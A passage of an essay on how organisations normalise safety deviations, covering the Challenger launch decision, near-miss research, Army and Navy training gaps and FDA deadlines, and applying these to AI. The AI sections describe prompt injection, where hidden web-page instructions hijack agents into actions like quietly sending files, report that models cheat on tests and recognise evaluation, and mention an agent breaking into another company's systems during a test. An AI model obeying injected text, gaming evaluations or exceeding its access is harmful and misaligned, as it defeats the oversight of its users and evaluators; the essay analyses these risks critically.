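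Later experiments studied storms instead of space missions. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, proposed that hearing about an earlier lucky escape makes people think a hazard is less likely to hurt them. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that people who had been through a near miss with a flood or hurricane took fewer precautions, and that the effect appeared among professional risk experts as well as the general public. Pilots' training emphasises learning from close calls, but Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, describes research in which outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, distorted pilots' views of past events.

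But a near miss can also frighten people into taking care. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied when near misses lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using decisions about a hurricane and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. The abstract, which Schneier (2015) shared in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, attributes the difference to interpretation. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur go on to take more risk, while people who see the same event as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to protect themselves. The engineer Boisjoly saw the burns on the shuttle's seals as a disaster that almost happened, but most of the managers above him saw them as one that did not occur.

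Evidence from real evacuations is less clear. In *Close encounters*, Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes that threatened the Carolinas in 1996. The first, Bertha, missed South Carolina. Dow and Cutter found no sign that this had made people there ignore the warnings about the second, Fran. The experiments also asked individuals to judge short scenarios, whereas a launch review involves many people with a lot of data. The experiments therefore make the managers' mistake easier to understand, but we can't use them to work out how much of the Challenger decision that mistake explains.

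### When success is a reason to trim the margin

An organisation that feels safer after each success may begin to cut its safeguards as well as accept old flaws. William Starbuck and Frances Milliken argued this about the space shuttle in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988). As successes accumulate, managers grow more confident and start to see safety margins as waste. Engineers and managers then adjust the system a little at a time, often for sensible reasons of cost or performance, until it fails.

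Feynman's appendix gives a well-documented example, the turbine blades in the shuttle engine's high-pressure fuel pump. The original rule, which NASA seems to have taken from aviation, was that two samples must each run without failure for twice as long as the part would be used. The aviation regulator counted any crack in a blade as a failure, to leave extra time before the blade could break. When cracks appeared in many of the shuttle's blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds.

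The factor of two had disappeared. NASA answered that the new limit was cautious because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them. The limit was also the time at which inspectors had found a crack, which could have formed at any point after the last inspection without one, at 1,100 seconds. Some later experiments produced cracks at 1,150. Feynman noted that the limit had to stay high because Challenger was to fly with an engine that would be very close to it by the end of the flight.

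NASA argued that only a broken blade should count as a failure. No blade had ever broken, so by this definition no engine had failed, and cracks became a matter for maintenance. Feynman agreed that this might be true. Three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades, and none of the blades had come off. But he asked how anyone could be sure that a crack would always grow too slowly to break a blade during a mission.

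Margins do use resources, and an organisation that could never reduce one would have to keep every precaution it started with. Feynman mentions that the aviation regulator was considering whether to count the time between crack and fracture as safe operating time. It would do so only where engineers had carefully analysed crack growth using known models, within a known range of experience, and with thoroughly tested materials. He thought the shuttle's engine met none of these conditions.

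It seems fair to expect anyone who proposes trimming a safety margin to have measured the margin itself, for instance by running parts until they break, and to know what makes it shrink. Twenty flights without a broken blade don't show whether the blades had plenty of life left or hardly any. It also matters what happens if the estimate is wrong. A baker who shortens the baking time by a minute finds out the same morning if that was a mistake and can change it back.

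### Prompt injection

Many AI systems now work as agents, which read documents and websites and then take actions, such as sending an email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may follow them as if they came from its user, which is called prompt injection. Johann Rehberger, who writes about AI security, argued in December 2025 that AI vendors have normalised prompt injection in Vaughan's sense.

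*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), a short post with the same title as Rehberger's essay, quotes the main steps of the argument. A language model does not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker has influenced what it reads. Vendors nonetheless let its output trigger actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, so they relax or drop human oversight and eventually "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

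Good evidence supports Rehberger's claim that the weakness is real and that the industry knows about it. In a July 2026 working draft on AI security policy, ekr states that nobody knows how to secure AI agents completely and that any third-party input may be malicious. *Agentic AI and Security* quotes Schneier's blunter statement that "zero agentic AI systems" are secure against these attacks and that most developers are pretending the problem isn't there. Prompt injection is therefore a known safety gap for any vendor that sells agents.

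His claim about how vendors came to accept it is harder to check. For the O-rings, we have the papers from successive reviews, which show how the argument for flying changed. Nobody outside the vendors has equivalent records for a commercial agent. A vendor that removes a confirmation step may have concluded that it was safe because nothing had gone wrong. Or it may have noticed that users clicked "yes" without reading, and put a stricter limit on what the agent could do. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because in both cases the vendor appears to have dropped human oversight.

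Willison had worried that people might not care without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face made headlines, but it began inside OpenAI's own test, so it doesn't show how often outsiders succeed in hijacking an agent. It did show that agents acting outside their limits can get into another company's systems, which makes the prospect of a successful hijack more serious.

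A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety from attackers than of safety from cold weather. The temperature in Florida did not depend on what the shuttle was carrying, but attackers go where there is something to steal. The risk can therefore jump once agents have access to bank accounts, even if the agents themselves don't change. And because millions of users may share one model, a hidden instruction that works on one user's agent may work on many others the same day. We would expect years without a large loss if agents were secure, but also if attackers had so far found easier ways to make money.

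### What millions of uses a day can reveal

AI developers can fairly reply that they have far more experience than NASA had. If a system handles ten million requests on its first day without a failure, and someone would have noticed one, the upper bound on p is already about 3 in 10 million. The shuttle could not have reached that figure in thousands of years. But this advantage depends heavily on the kind of failure. The table uses invented rates and covers 30 days, or 300 million requests.

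| Kind of failure | Expected failures | Expected number noticed | Chance that nobody notices any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 requests, always noticed | 3,000 | 3,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 billion requests, always noticed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 requests, but people notice only 1 failure in 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| Every request with a certain trigger, which nobody has sent yet | 0 | 0 | 100% |

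The first row shows the case where a developer can safely learn from experience. If an agent drafts emails badly, users complain within hours, and the harm is small because they read each draft before sending it. The developer can loosen a safeguard on such an agent in small steps and tighten it again if complaints rise.

The developer sees the same record in the second and third rows, although the third includes 3,000 failures. To allow for hidden failures, we multiply p by d, the chance that someone notices a failure when it happens, which gives (1 − pd)ⁿ. When d is 1 in 10,000, a month of data is about as informative as 30,000 thoroughly checked requests. Prompt injection can easily go unnoticed, because an agent that quietly sends a file to a stranger may also finish the task its user gave it. A developer can therefore learn more from better monitoring than from many more users.

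In the last row, the relevant n is the number of requests that contained the trigger. This is zero, so a clean record is certain whether the trigger works every time or never, and the developer has learned nothing about it from 300 million requests. NASA was in the same position with joints that had never flown near freezing. With an AI system, though, someone can search for the trigger and use it again as soon as they find it.

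A new version of the model takes n back towards zero. The old record is still some evidence if the two versions are alike, but the developer doesn't yet know how alike they are. In its first hour the new version handles about 417,000 requests. A fault that affects one request in a million has a 66 per cent chance of not occurring in that hour, though it will almost certainly occur within a day. If the developer replaces the model every three months, a fault that affects one request in a billion has about a 40 per cent chance of never occurring before the model is replaced. Giving an existing model a new tool, such as the ability to make payments, has the same effect as releasing a new version, but on a smaller scale.

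A high volume of use does little to rule out the worst outcomes. Ten million requests a day without a disaster give a very low upper bound on the risk per request, but the system will also handle ten million requests tomorrow, so the higher volume does not lower the bound on disasters per year. After one clean year, that bound is always about three disasters in the next year, whether the system handles a thousand requests a day or a billion, and it rises to about six if use doubles. No developer could defend a release by showing that it expects at most three cases a year of what OpenAI's framework calls severe harm.

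## How shortages of time, staff and money turn gaps into routine

NASA made its decisions about burned O-rings and falling foam in formal reviews, which left records for investigators. Most departures from a safety rule never reach a review. A technician skips a check because the shift is two people short, or a manager cuts a day of training to stay within budget, and neither would say they had accepted a risk. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) explains how many small savings like these can bring an organisation close to an accident without anyone intending it.

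### Drift towards the safety boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, pictured daily work as a space with three boundaries. An organisation that crosses the economic boundary runs out of money. If it crosses the workload boundary, its staff can't cope, and if it crosses the safety boundary, it loses control of a dangerous process. Inside the space, people have a lot of freedom because instructions can't cover every circumstance. They keep trying small variations in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compared to the random movements of molecules in a gas.

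The variations soon stop being random, because managers favour the cheaper ones and workers favour the easier ones. People see the economic and workload boundaries every day, in their budgets and their tired colleagues, so they move away from those and towards the safety boundary, which they get no warning of until something goes wrong.

The safety boundary is hard to see because engineers give dangerous systems several defences to keep one failure from causing an accident, so nothing happens when someone lets one defence lapse. The boundary also shifts with other people's choices. An operator who skips a gauge reading is fairly safe while the alarm works, but not once the maintenance department has postponed repairing it, and the operator may never hear about the delay. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay wherever the pressure to save money dominates.

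Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. In his diagram of the causes, a shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks routinely came aboard overloaded, and the ferry carried too many passengers, all of which made it less stable. The company had also moved the ferry to Zeebrugge, where the berth required a different docking procedure, and its managers were pressing the crew for time. The people who made these choices worked in different departments and firms, each trying to save money or time in their own area, and none of them was in a position to see the combined effect.

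Rasmussen thought that the conditions for an accident like this are already in place before the final mistake, so if the crew had avoided that mistake, another would very likely have triggered the accident later. This is hard to test. His diagram also has no units, so a manager can't use it to measure how close the safety boundary is or how fast the work is moving towards it, and after an accident almost any company's history can be drawn as a drift towards that boundary. The model is more useful beforehand, as a guide to which defences to check, namely those whose loss nobody would notice.

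### How a workaround becomes the method

Rasmussen also argued that people practically never follow rules exactly. Civil servants can deliberately bring an office to a halt by obeying every rule. Even nuclear plant operators modify their instructions, often sensibly. So after an accident, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule by following normal practice.

In *Violations and migrations in health care*, Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues (2006) take a similar view of hospitals. They define a violation as a deliberate deviation from standard procedure and argue that violations can be a mark of a safe system, because people can only break a rule where one exists. In extremely safe systems, violations may even be more frequent than errors. Amalberti and colleagues think managers cannot eliminate violations but can keep them within limits, partly by relaxing rules that are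 too tight and partly by having colleagues check one another.

An invented example shows how a workaround can spread on a hospital ward. A nurse has to scan each patient's wristband before giving a drug. One night the scanner's battery is flat, so she types in the number by hand and finds this is quicker. Others on the shift start doing the same. The ward manager gets no more complaints about flat batteries and stops ordering new ones. Half a year later, an experienced nurse teaches typing in the number to a new colleague, who has never heard of the rule the first nurse knew she was breaking. Staff are now unaware of both the safety gap and the shortage that led to it.

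Research on hospitals and pharmacies supports parts of this account. According to Churruca, Ellis and Braithwaite (2018), in *‘Broken hospital windows’*, existing work suggests that workarounds help normalise unwarranted departures from safe practice in healthcare. They ask whether visible disorder on a ward encourages more disorder, as broken windows are supposed to do in a street, and say this may still need studying. *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, a study of community pharmacies, cites research that links violations to staff's individual and shared beliefs about whether the rules apply to their work. It adds that people sometimes break procedures with good intentions. An inspector who looks only for careless individuals would therefore miss much of the problem.

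### Why organisations do not catch up later

A manager who cuts corners in a busy month usually means to make up for it when things are quieter. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain why this rarely happens. They built a model from more than a dozen case studies they had carried out in industries such as chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors.

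In the model, output is the hours people spend on production multiplied by their capability, or how much they produce per hour. Capability depends on maintenance, training and finding the causes of faults, and it declines when people neglect these. A manager who is behind target can ask for more hours or try to raise capability. Extra hours raise output immediately, while improving a simple process takes months and improving something as complex as product development can take years. So managers ask for more hours, and when staff have no more hours to give, they take time from maintenance and training.

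An invented example shows what Repenning and Sterman call the capability trap. A team works 40 hours a week, 32 on production and 8 on upkeep. Its output is its production hours multiplied by its capability, which starts at 1, so it produces 32 units a week. Moving six hours from upkeep to production immediately raises output to 38 units, but suppose capability then falls by 3 per cent a week. After six weeks the team produces 38 × 0.97⁶, or 31.7 units, slightly less than at the start. The manager moves the last two hours of upkeep to production as well, which raises output to 33.3, but two weeks later it is below 32 again. There are now no upkeep hours left to move, and returning to 8 hours of upkeep would at first reduce output to about 25 units when the team is already behind.

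Managers are slow to recognise the trap because the first results seem to prove them right. In an example from the article, a manager presses staff for six more productive hours a week each. They find two hours by cutting breaks and web surfing, and four by dropping training, experiments and improvement work. The manager sees a gain of six hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and pushes harder the next time. The staff have good reason to hide what they dropped. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first.

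Repenning and Sterman built the model from the cases it explains, so those cases cannot also test it, and the model doesn't show how common the trap is. They were also studying production, where neglect eventually shows up as scrap and broken machines, whereas neglected safety work may not show up at all. A plant with an untested alarm produces as much as before, and its managers can point to the kind of clean record that NASA's managers relied on. We therefore expect the trap to last longer when the neglected work is a safeguard.

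### US Army officers and mandatory training

The US Army has required more training of its officers than they have days for. *Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 Army War College study which found that higher headquarters required 297 days of training from company commanders, who had 256 training days available. In 2012, the Army's inspector general looked at how units at 16 locations were coping with the requirements of the Army's cycle for preparing units to deploy. Companies could not complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of the locations.

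Commanders in this position had to leave something out, but reporting the omission was seldom a real option. To find out what happened instead, Wong and Gerras, both retired Army officers, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains at two training bases to former brigade commanders and staff at the Pentagon. Many at first denied ever making a false report, but after about 20 minutes officers usually began to hint otherwise, and then gave examples. A nine-man squad would pick its smartest member to take an online course nine times, once under each man's name. One unit delivered its quarterly training on sexual assault by gathering the platoons around a radio and telling them not to touch girls. Another reported for months that 90 per cent of its vehicles were ready, though the captain knew they would all break down if they had to move.

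One captain described joining his first platoon and finding the sergeant printing certificates with people's names on them. When he asked what the sergeant was doing, the sergeant answered, "Mandatory training!" The captain remembered being struck by how accepted this was. His account is close to the invented hospital ward, except that here the new arrival could still tell that something was wrong.

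Most of the people who received the reports also knew they were unreliable. Pentagon staff told Wong and Gerras that they did not trust the compliance data, and some had sent in false figures themselves when they served in units. This differs from the structural secrecy at NASA because both sides knew about the problem. They carried on because the reports let headquarters answer questions from Congress on time.

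Some of these choices were sensible. A captain with four hours between missions in a war zone said he copied old slides into his incident reports so that he could plan the next operation. But false reports of "100 per cent" on every line hid the serious omissions along with the trivial ones, so a headquarters could not tell them apart. Officers also described units that fired back at attackers without an accurate location for the target, and kept quiet about it.

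Wong and Gerras attribute much of this to what psychologists call ethical fading, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he signs for a counselling session that never took place, but after years of doing so he thinks of it as paperwork.

The calendar arithmetic is strong evidence that the requirements were impossible to meet, at least in 2002. The evidence on lying is weaker. Wong and Gerras did not draw a random sample or count how often officers lied, so the discussions cannot establish their claim that most officers routinely lie. Audacy reported that a later study by RAND, a research institute, also found that overloaded soldiers may misrepresent the truth instead of pushing back. A platoon sergeant told RAND that he had 90 people and three computers.

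### US Navy crews in Japan

In 2017, the US Navy had four serious accidents at sea, in which 17 sailors died. Ten of the sailors died when the destroyer John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near Singapore in August. Three of the four accidents involved ships based in Yokosuka, Japan. The most useful figures on those ships' crews come from *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton, 2017), Senate testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

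The Navy had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017, but it kept about 100 deployed throughout, so each ship had to spend more time away. It also based more ships abroad, where they can spend more time on operations. The planned schedules for cruisers and destroyers show where the extra time came from. Sustainment is time when a ship must stay ready to deploy.

| Share of planned time | Based in the US | Based in Japan |
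|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 18% | 33% |
| Training | 26% | 0% |
| Deployment | 19% | 67% |
| Sustainment | 36% | 0% |

Crews in Japan trained while under way or in the short gaps between voyages, a practice Navy staff called "train on the margins". In January 2015, 7 per cent of these crews' warfare certifications had expired. By June 2017, 37 per cent had expired, more than two thirds of them for at least five months. These figures count certifications, of which each ship holds several. The share of ships affected was higher, as CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 cruisers and destroyers in Japan had expired certifications in seamanship and two kinds of warfare. USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) adds that waivers for maintenance were increasing.

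The Navy knew about this gap. GAO had described it in May 2015 and recommended a schedule the ships could sustain. The Defense Department agreed and reported that year that it had drawn up new schedules. In August 2017, Navy officials said the schedules for cruisers and destroyers were still under review and no ship was using them. The ships kept sailing after their certifications expired, although an expiry date, like a review date on a waiver, should force a new decision.

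The Navy had also reduced its crews in the early 2000s to save money on personnel, without analysis to support the cuts. Some sailors ended up working more than 100 hours a week. Ships deteriorated with fewer people to maintain them, and GAO found that the resulting costs outweighed the savings. This fits the capability trap well. Between 2011 and 2016, maintenance overruns kept ships from training or operating for a total of 6,603 days.

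It is harder to show that expired certifications caused the collisions. The Maritime Executive's *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (2017) reports GAO's finding that the McCain lacked 6 of 10 certifications and that the Fitzgerald, a destroyer in a separate fatal collision that summer, lacked all 10. The Navy objected to the findings. A crew can be competent without a current certificate, and ships that spend two thirds of their time deployed would have more accidents than others even with perfect training. The figures do show that the Navy sent these crews out without up-to-date evidence that they were ready.

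### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Two fatal collisions are too few to show whether ships with expired certifications have more accidents than ships with current ones. A study of drug approvals covered enough decisions to make a similar comparison. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the agency aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and two colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that new drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems once they were on the market.

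The FDA disagreed, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. The agency found mistakes in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them in a letter to the journal, said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and published new figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected data cover 88 drugs that the agency approved close to a deadline between 1993 and 2005. These drugs had a 15 per cent chance of later being flagged for a severe safety problem. Carpenter maintained that the link between approvals close to a deadline and later safety problems remained.

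The errors mattered because fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs, so moving a few from one group to the other could change the result noticeably. Another possible explanation is that reviewers take longer over drugs with worrying trial results, so these drugs reach the deadline undecided and would cause more trouble later whatever the deadline. The study is good evidence of a link between deadlines and safety problems but weaker evidence that rushing caused them.

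Psychiatric Times reported that Carpenter and his colleagues recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines. They expected this to keep reviews just as efficient without the added risk. Extra reviewers, like deadlines, can speed up a review, but they do so by shortening the work itself.

### Testing time at AI developers

The best-documented case of compressed testing at an AI developer is OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024. The main source is a Washington Post report, republished by the Sun Journal, that cites three anonymous people. They said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the company's new tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date set by its leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party.

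A representative of the team that ran the tests, also unnamed, confirmed that they had taken a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future.

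The representative described preparations that make the week look less reckless. The team had practised for a few weeks beforehand and had human testers standing by in several cities. In April, he had agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A bad result could therefore have changed what OpenAI released without forcing it to miss the launch date.

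A fallback only helps if someone recognises the bad result in time, though. A week may be enough to run prepared tests, but someone also needs time to investigate any strange scores. The team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. Employees expected the model to pass, and nothing in the report suggests that they were wrong. But if a launch goes well after one week of tests, the next team that asks for three weeks will have to explain why it needs them.

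The evidence from 2026 covers more testers but gives less detail about any one release. In Axios' July article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they get far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios does not name the testers, models or developers, and it quotes no developer's response to the complaint. We therefore can't tell whether one company or several changed their practice, or by how much.

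The article also describes how outside researchers often get one connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and have to share it with other testers. Suppose the cap is 24,000 requests a day and four groups share it equally. If one attempt at a hacking task takes 200 requests, each group can make 30 attempts a day. In five days that is 150 attempts, or three for each of 50 tasks. A model that would succeed 63 per cent of the time still has a 5 per cent chance of failing three times in a row, so three failures are weak evidence that it isn't dangerous. In 20 days the group could make 12 attempts per task, and a model would have the same 5 per cent chance of failing them all only if its success rate were as low as 22 per cent.

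Money limits what evaluators can test for. A client asked Chris Canal, who runs the AI evaluation company EquiStamp, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. He would also be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. When he raised this with an AI company, it suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

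Evaluators need harder tests because models now get high scores on many of the old ones. Repenning and Sterman observed that improvements wear out faster in organisations whose products change quickly, and a test for AI models can become useless within a few releases. If a team spends all its time testing the next model, it has no time to build the tests it will need for later models.

### Whether automated tests make up for lost time

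A developer can reply that the length of testing is a poor measure of its quality. Software can run thousands of tests overnight that would take human experts weeks, so a week of testing in 2026 may cover more than a month did in 2023. This argument is strong when the tests are well understood and the new model differs little from the last one. If the developer has also tested earlier versions for months, a short final check of the finished model could be reasonable.

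Automation helps with a shortage of staff, but not with a cap on requests. The groups in the example above would use up their share of the connection no matter how fast their software ran. Software also can't do much to speed up a laboratory study or a trial with human volunteers, and people still have to decide what a surprising result means.

More runs also don't help if the test itself is misleading. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in tests and learn to tell when someone is evaluating them. A model that behaves well because it has recognised the test may do so ten thousand times, and those results will look more convincing than results from ten runs. Finding out whether this is happening takes slow work by people who know the model well, and short schedules tend to leave too little time for it.

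Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, questions the focus on release dates because he argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm before release, during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test at OpenAI the week before the Axios article, supports his argument. If he is right, giving evaluators two more weeks just before release would help less than giving them access months earlier. But evaluators cannot insist on either. Chan pointed out that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". He attributed both the short testing windows and the limited access to this.

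The value of automation for safety also depends on what a developer does with the time it saves. In the few successful cases that Repenning and Sterman studied, leaders often put the hours saved by better methods into further improvement. An AI developer could do the same by having its experts investigate odd results while software runs the routine tests. If it launches earlier instead, it will know little more than before about the dangers its automated tests miss, and have less time to find them.

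## Informal and unauthorised sign-off

In a sign-off, a named person or body with authority accepts a risk and lets work proceed. Sign-off is informal when people consent outside the required procedure, for instance through a verbal assurance or through silence that others take as agreement. A release or test is unauthorised if it goes ahead without the approval that the organisation's own rules require.

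A release can also have every required approval and be a bad decision because the approvers didn't know enough. If staff skip approvals, somebody has to enforce them, but stricter enforcement doesn't help when bad news isn't reaching the approvers, because they will still sign without knowing about the problems.

### What a valid sign-off needs

The person who signs needs the authority to refuse, since otherwise their signature shows only that they received the request. They also need the relevant information, including whether the people closest to the problem disagree with the recommendation.

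Independence from the schedule is harder to arrange, because most people senior enough to stop work are also responsible for finishing it. The manager of the invented chemical depot recorded her decision properly, but she also had a delivery due on Monday. Organisations can get some independence by requiring agreement from a second person whose job does not depend on meeting the deadline.

There should be a record of who accepted which risk and why. The record often triggers the next check, so unrecorded work may go uninspected. The record must also be true, unlike the certificates US Army units produced for training that nobody had given.

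Sign-off can go wrong in ordinary ways. A manager signs off something that only his superiors may approve. A chairman asks if anyone objects, hears nothing and records that everyone agreed. A colleague says the lawyers have cleared it, and nobody checks with them. Someone closes an item in a tracking system because it is old. In other cases, the people who know most about a danger can object, but the work goes ahead regardless.

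### The O-ring problem closed on paper

Days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's staff marked the O-ring problem closed although nobody had fixed it. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Rogers Commission that closing a problem normally meant engineers had taken corrective action and checked that it worked. His request to close the O-ring problem gave 17 reasons, including tests that Thiokol was still planning. Allan McDonald, who ran Thiokol's booster motor project, forwarded the request to Marshall with a memo noting that the problem would not be fully resolved for some time. Commission member Robert Rummel concluded that somebody "doesn't want to be bothered with flight-by-flight reviews".

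Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, blamed this closure for keeping the O-rings out of the launch review, but the main flight readiness review took place on 15 January, eight days before the closing entry. On 9 January, Joe Kilminster, the Thiokol vice-president in charge of the booster programme, had already signed a certificate of flight readiness that did not mention the O-rings. An 18 December entry recording Thiokol's request for closure may have had some effect. But the people preparing the review knew about the erosion regardless of what the tracking system showed, and they left it out.

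### The engineers' recommendation

On 27 January, NASA called off the day's launch because of crosswinds. The forecast for the next morning's launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were worried about the seals. One of them, Robert Ebeling, telephoned McDonald, the company's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. McDonald testified to the Rogers Commission that he told Ebeling to involve Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a lowest safe temperature. He said this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one.

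The first conference call took place at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions. Lovingood suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to.

The second call, at 8:45 pm, connected Utah, Florida and Marshall's offices in Alabama. Lund recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. Mulloy then asked Kilminster, who usually gave him Thiokol's formal recommendation, and Kilminster also said no. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled at the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. The procedure had worked so far, because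 Thiokol had advised against launching and NASA accepted that this was enough to stop the launch.

Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. He said such a limit might prevent NASA from launching until April. This was a fair objection to a new permanent rule, but a much shorter delay could have met the engineers' concern that night. McDonald recalled that Marshall's manager at Kennedy expected morning temperatures in the fifties by about Thursday, two days after the planned launch.

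The engineers' evidence was also weaker than it could have been. The worst soot had appeared after the coldest flight, but a flight at 75°F had leaked soot too, which seemed to show that temperature made no difference. When someone asked Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had been warning about the seals since the previous summer, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The people on the call were comparing only the flights with damage. The Rogers Commission later added the undamaged ones:

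| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with heat damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the pattern, because the dividing line can be chosen after seeing the data. Still, Thiokol and NASA had all these figures. Aerossurance notes that the statistician Edward Tufte thinks a complete presentation would probably have led to a different decision.

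### The managers' private discussion

Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer, but Thiokol kept its line muted for half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room in Utah, said they had to make a management decision. Two engineers kept arguing. Arnold Thompson walked up to the managers and sketched the joint on a pad, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he felt nobody was listening.

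Mason then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund, Mason, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, agreed to recommend the launch. According to Boisjoly, no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

The managers argued that a primary O-ring could lose three times as much material as in the worst earlier case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would hold if the primary failed. But the deepest cut tested was 125 thousandths of an inch, only about 2.4 times the deepest burn in a field joint, which was 53 thousandths. NASA had also officially stopped counting on the secondary ring as a backup in 1982.

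The participants disagreed about why Thiokol changed its position. Mulloy denied that NASA had told the company to reconsider. Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him, while Lund said they had made him wonder what he had missed. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". If that is right, Thiokol's approval was not independent, even though everyone who gave it had the authority to do so.

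Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer's advice and then decide otherwise. But NASA's people had not heard the discussion, and the new recommendation reached them as the considered view of the whole company.

### Who signed and who refused

At about 11 pm, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that by the next morning Reinartz had described Thiokol and the center as unanimous. Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight.

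An engineer who objected would have had to contradict his own vice-president in front of NASA, the company's customer, minutes after losing the argument in private, so the engineers' silence was weak evidence that they agreed. Boisjoly felt he had done all he could. NASA would have learned more by asking Lund's engineers one at a time whether they would launch, which might have taken five minutes.

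Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, with a signature. McDonald thought he would have to sign because he represented Thiokol at the launch site, and he said he wouldn't. Kilminster signed instead and faxed the page at about 11:45 pm. McDonald later corrected newspaper reports that his superior had overruled him, telling the Rogers Commission under oath, "I chose not to sign that." Mulloy testified that he knew of nobody asking McDonald to sign and that Kilminster signed all such documents. McDonald could not remember anyone requiring a signature for an issue that arose so late.

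Kilminster was probably authorised to sign, and the fax properly recorded what Thiokol recommended, but it left out that the engineers had opposed the launch. When Lucas heard at 5 am that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching, the signed page reassured him, and he told nobody higher up.

McDonald had kept arguing after the call. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why NASA had launched outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified. He also cited ice on the launch pad and a storm that had driven off the ships sent to recover the boosters as reasons to wait. The NASA managers said these matters were not his concern but that they would pass them on as advice. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice, but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy said they left the O-rings out because the launch broke no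 rule and needed no waiver, so he and Reinartz could settle the matter at their own level.

McDonald had no doubt that his warning would reach the top, because that was how the reviews worked. But Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, authorised the launch and later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known.

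### Who has to prove what

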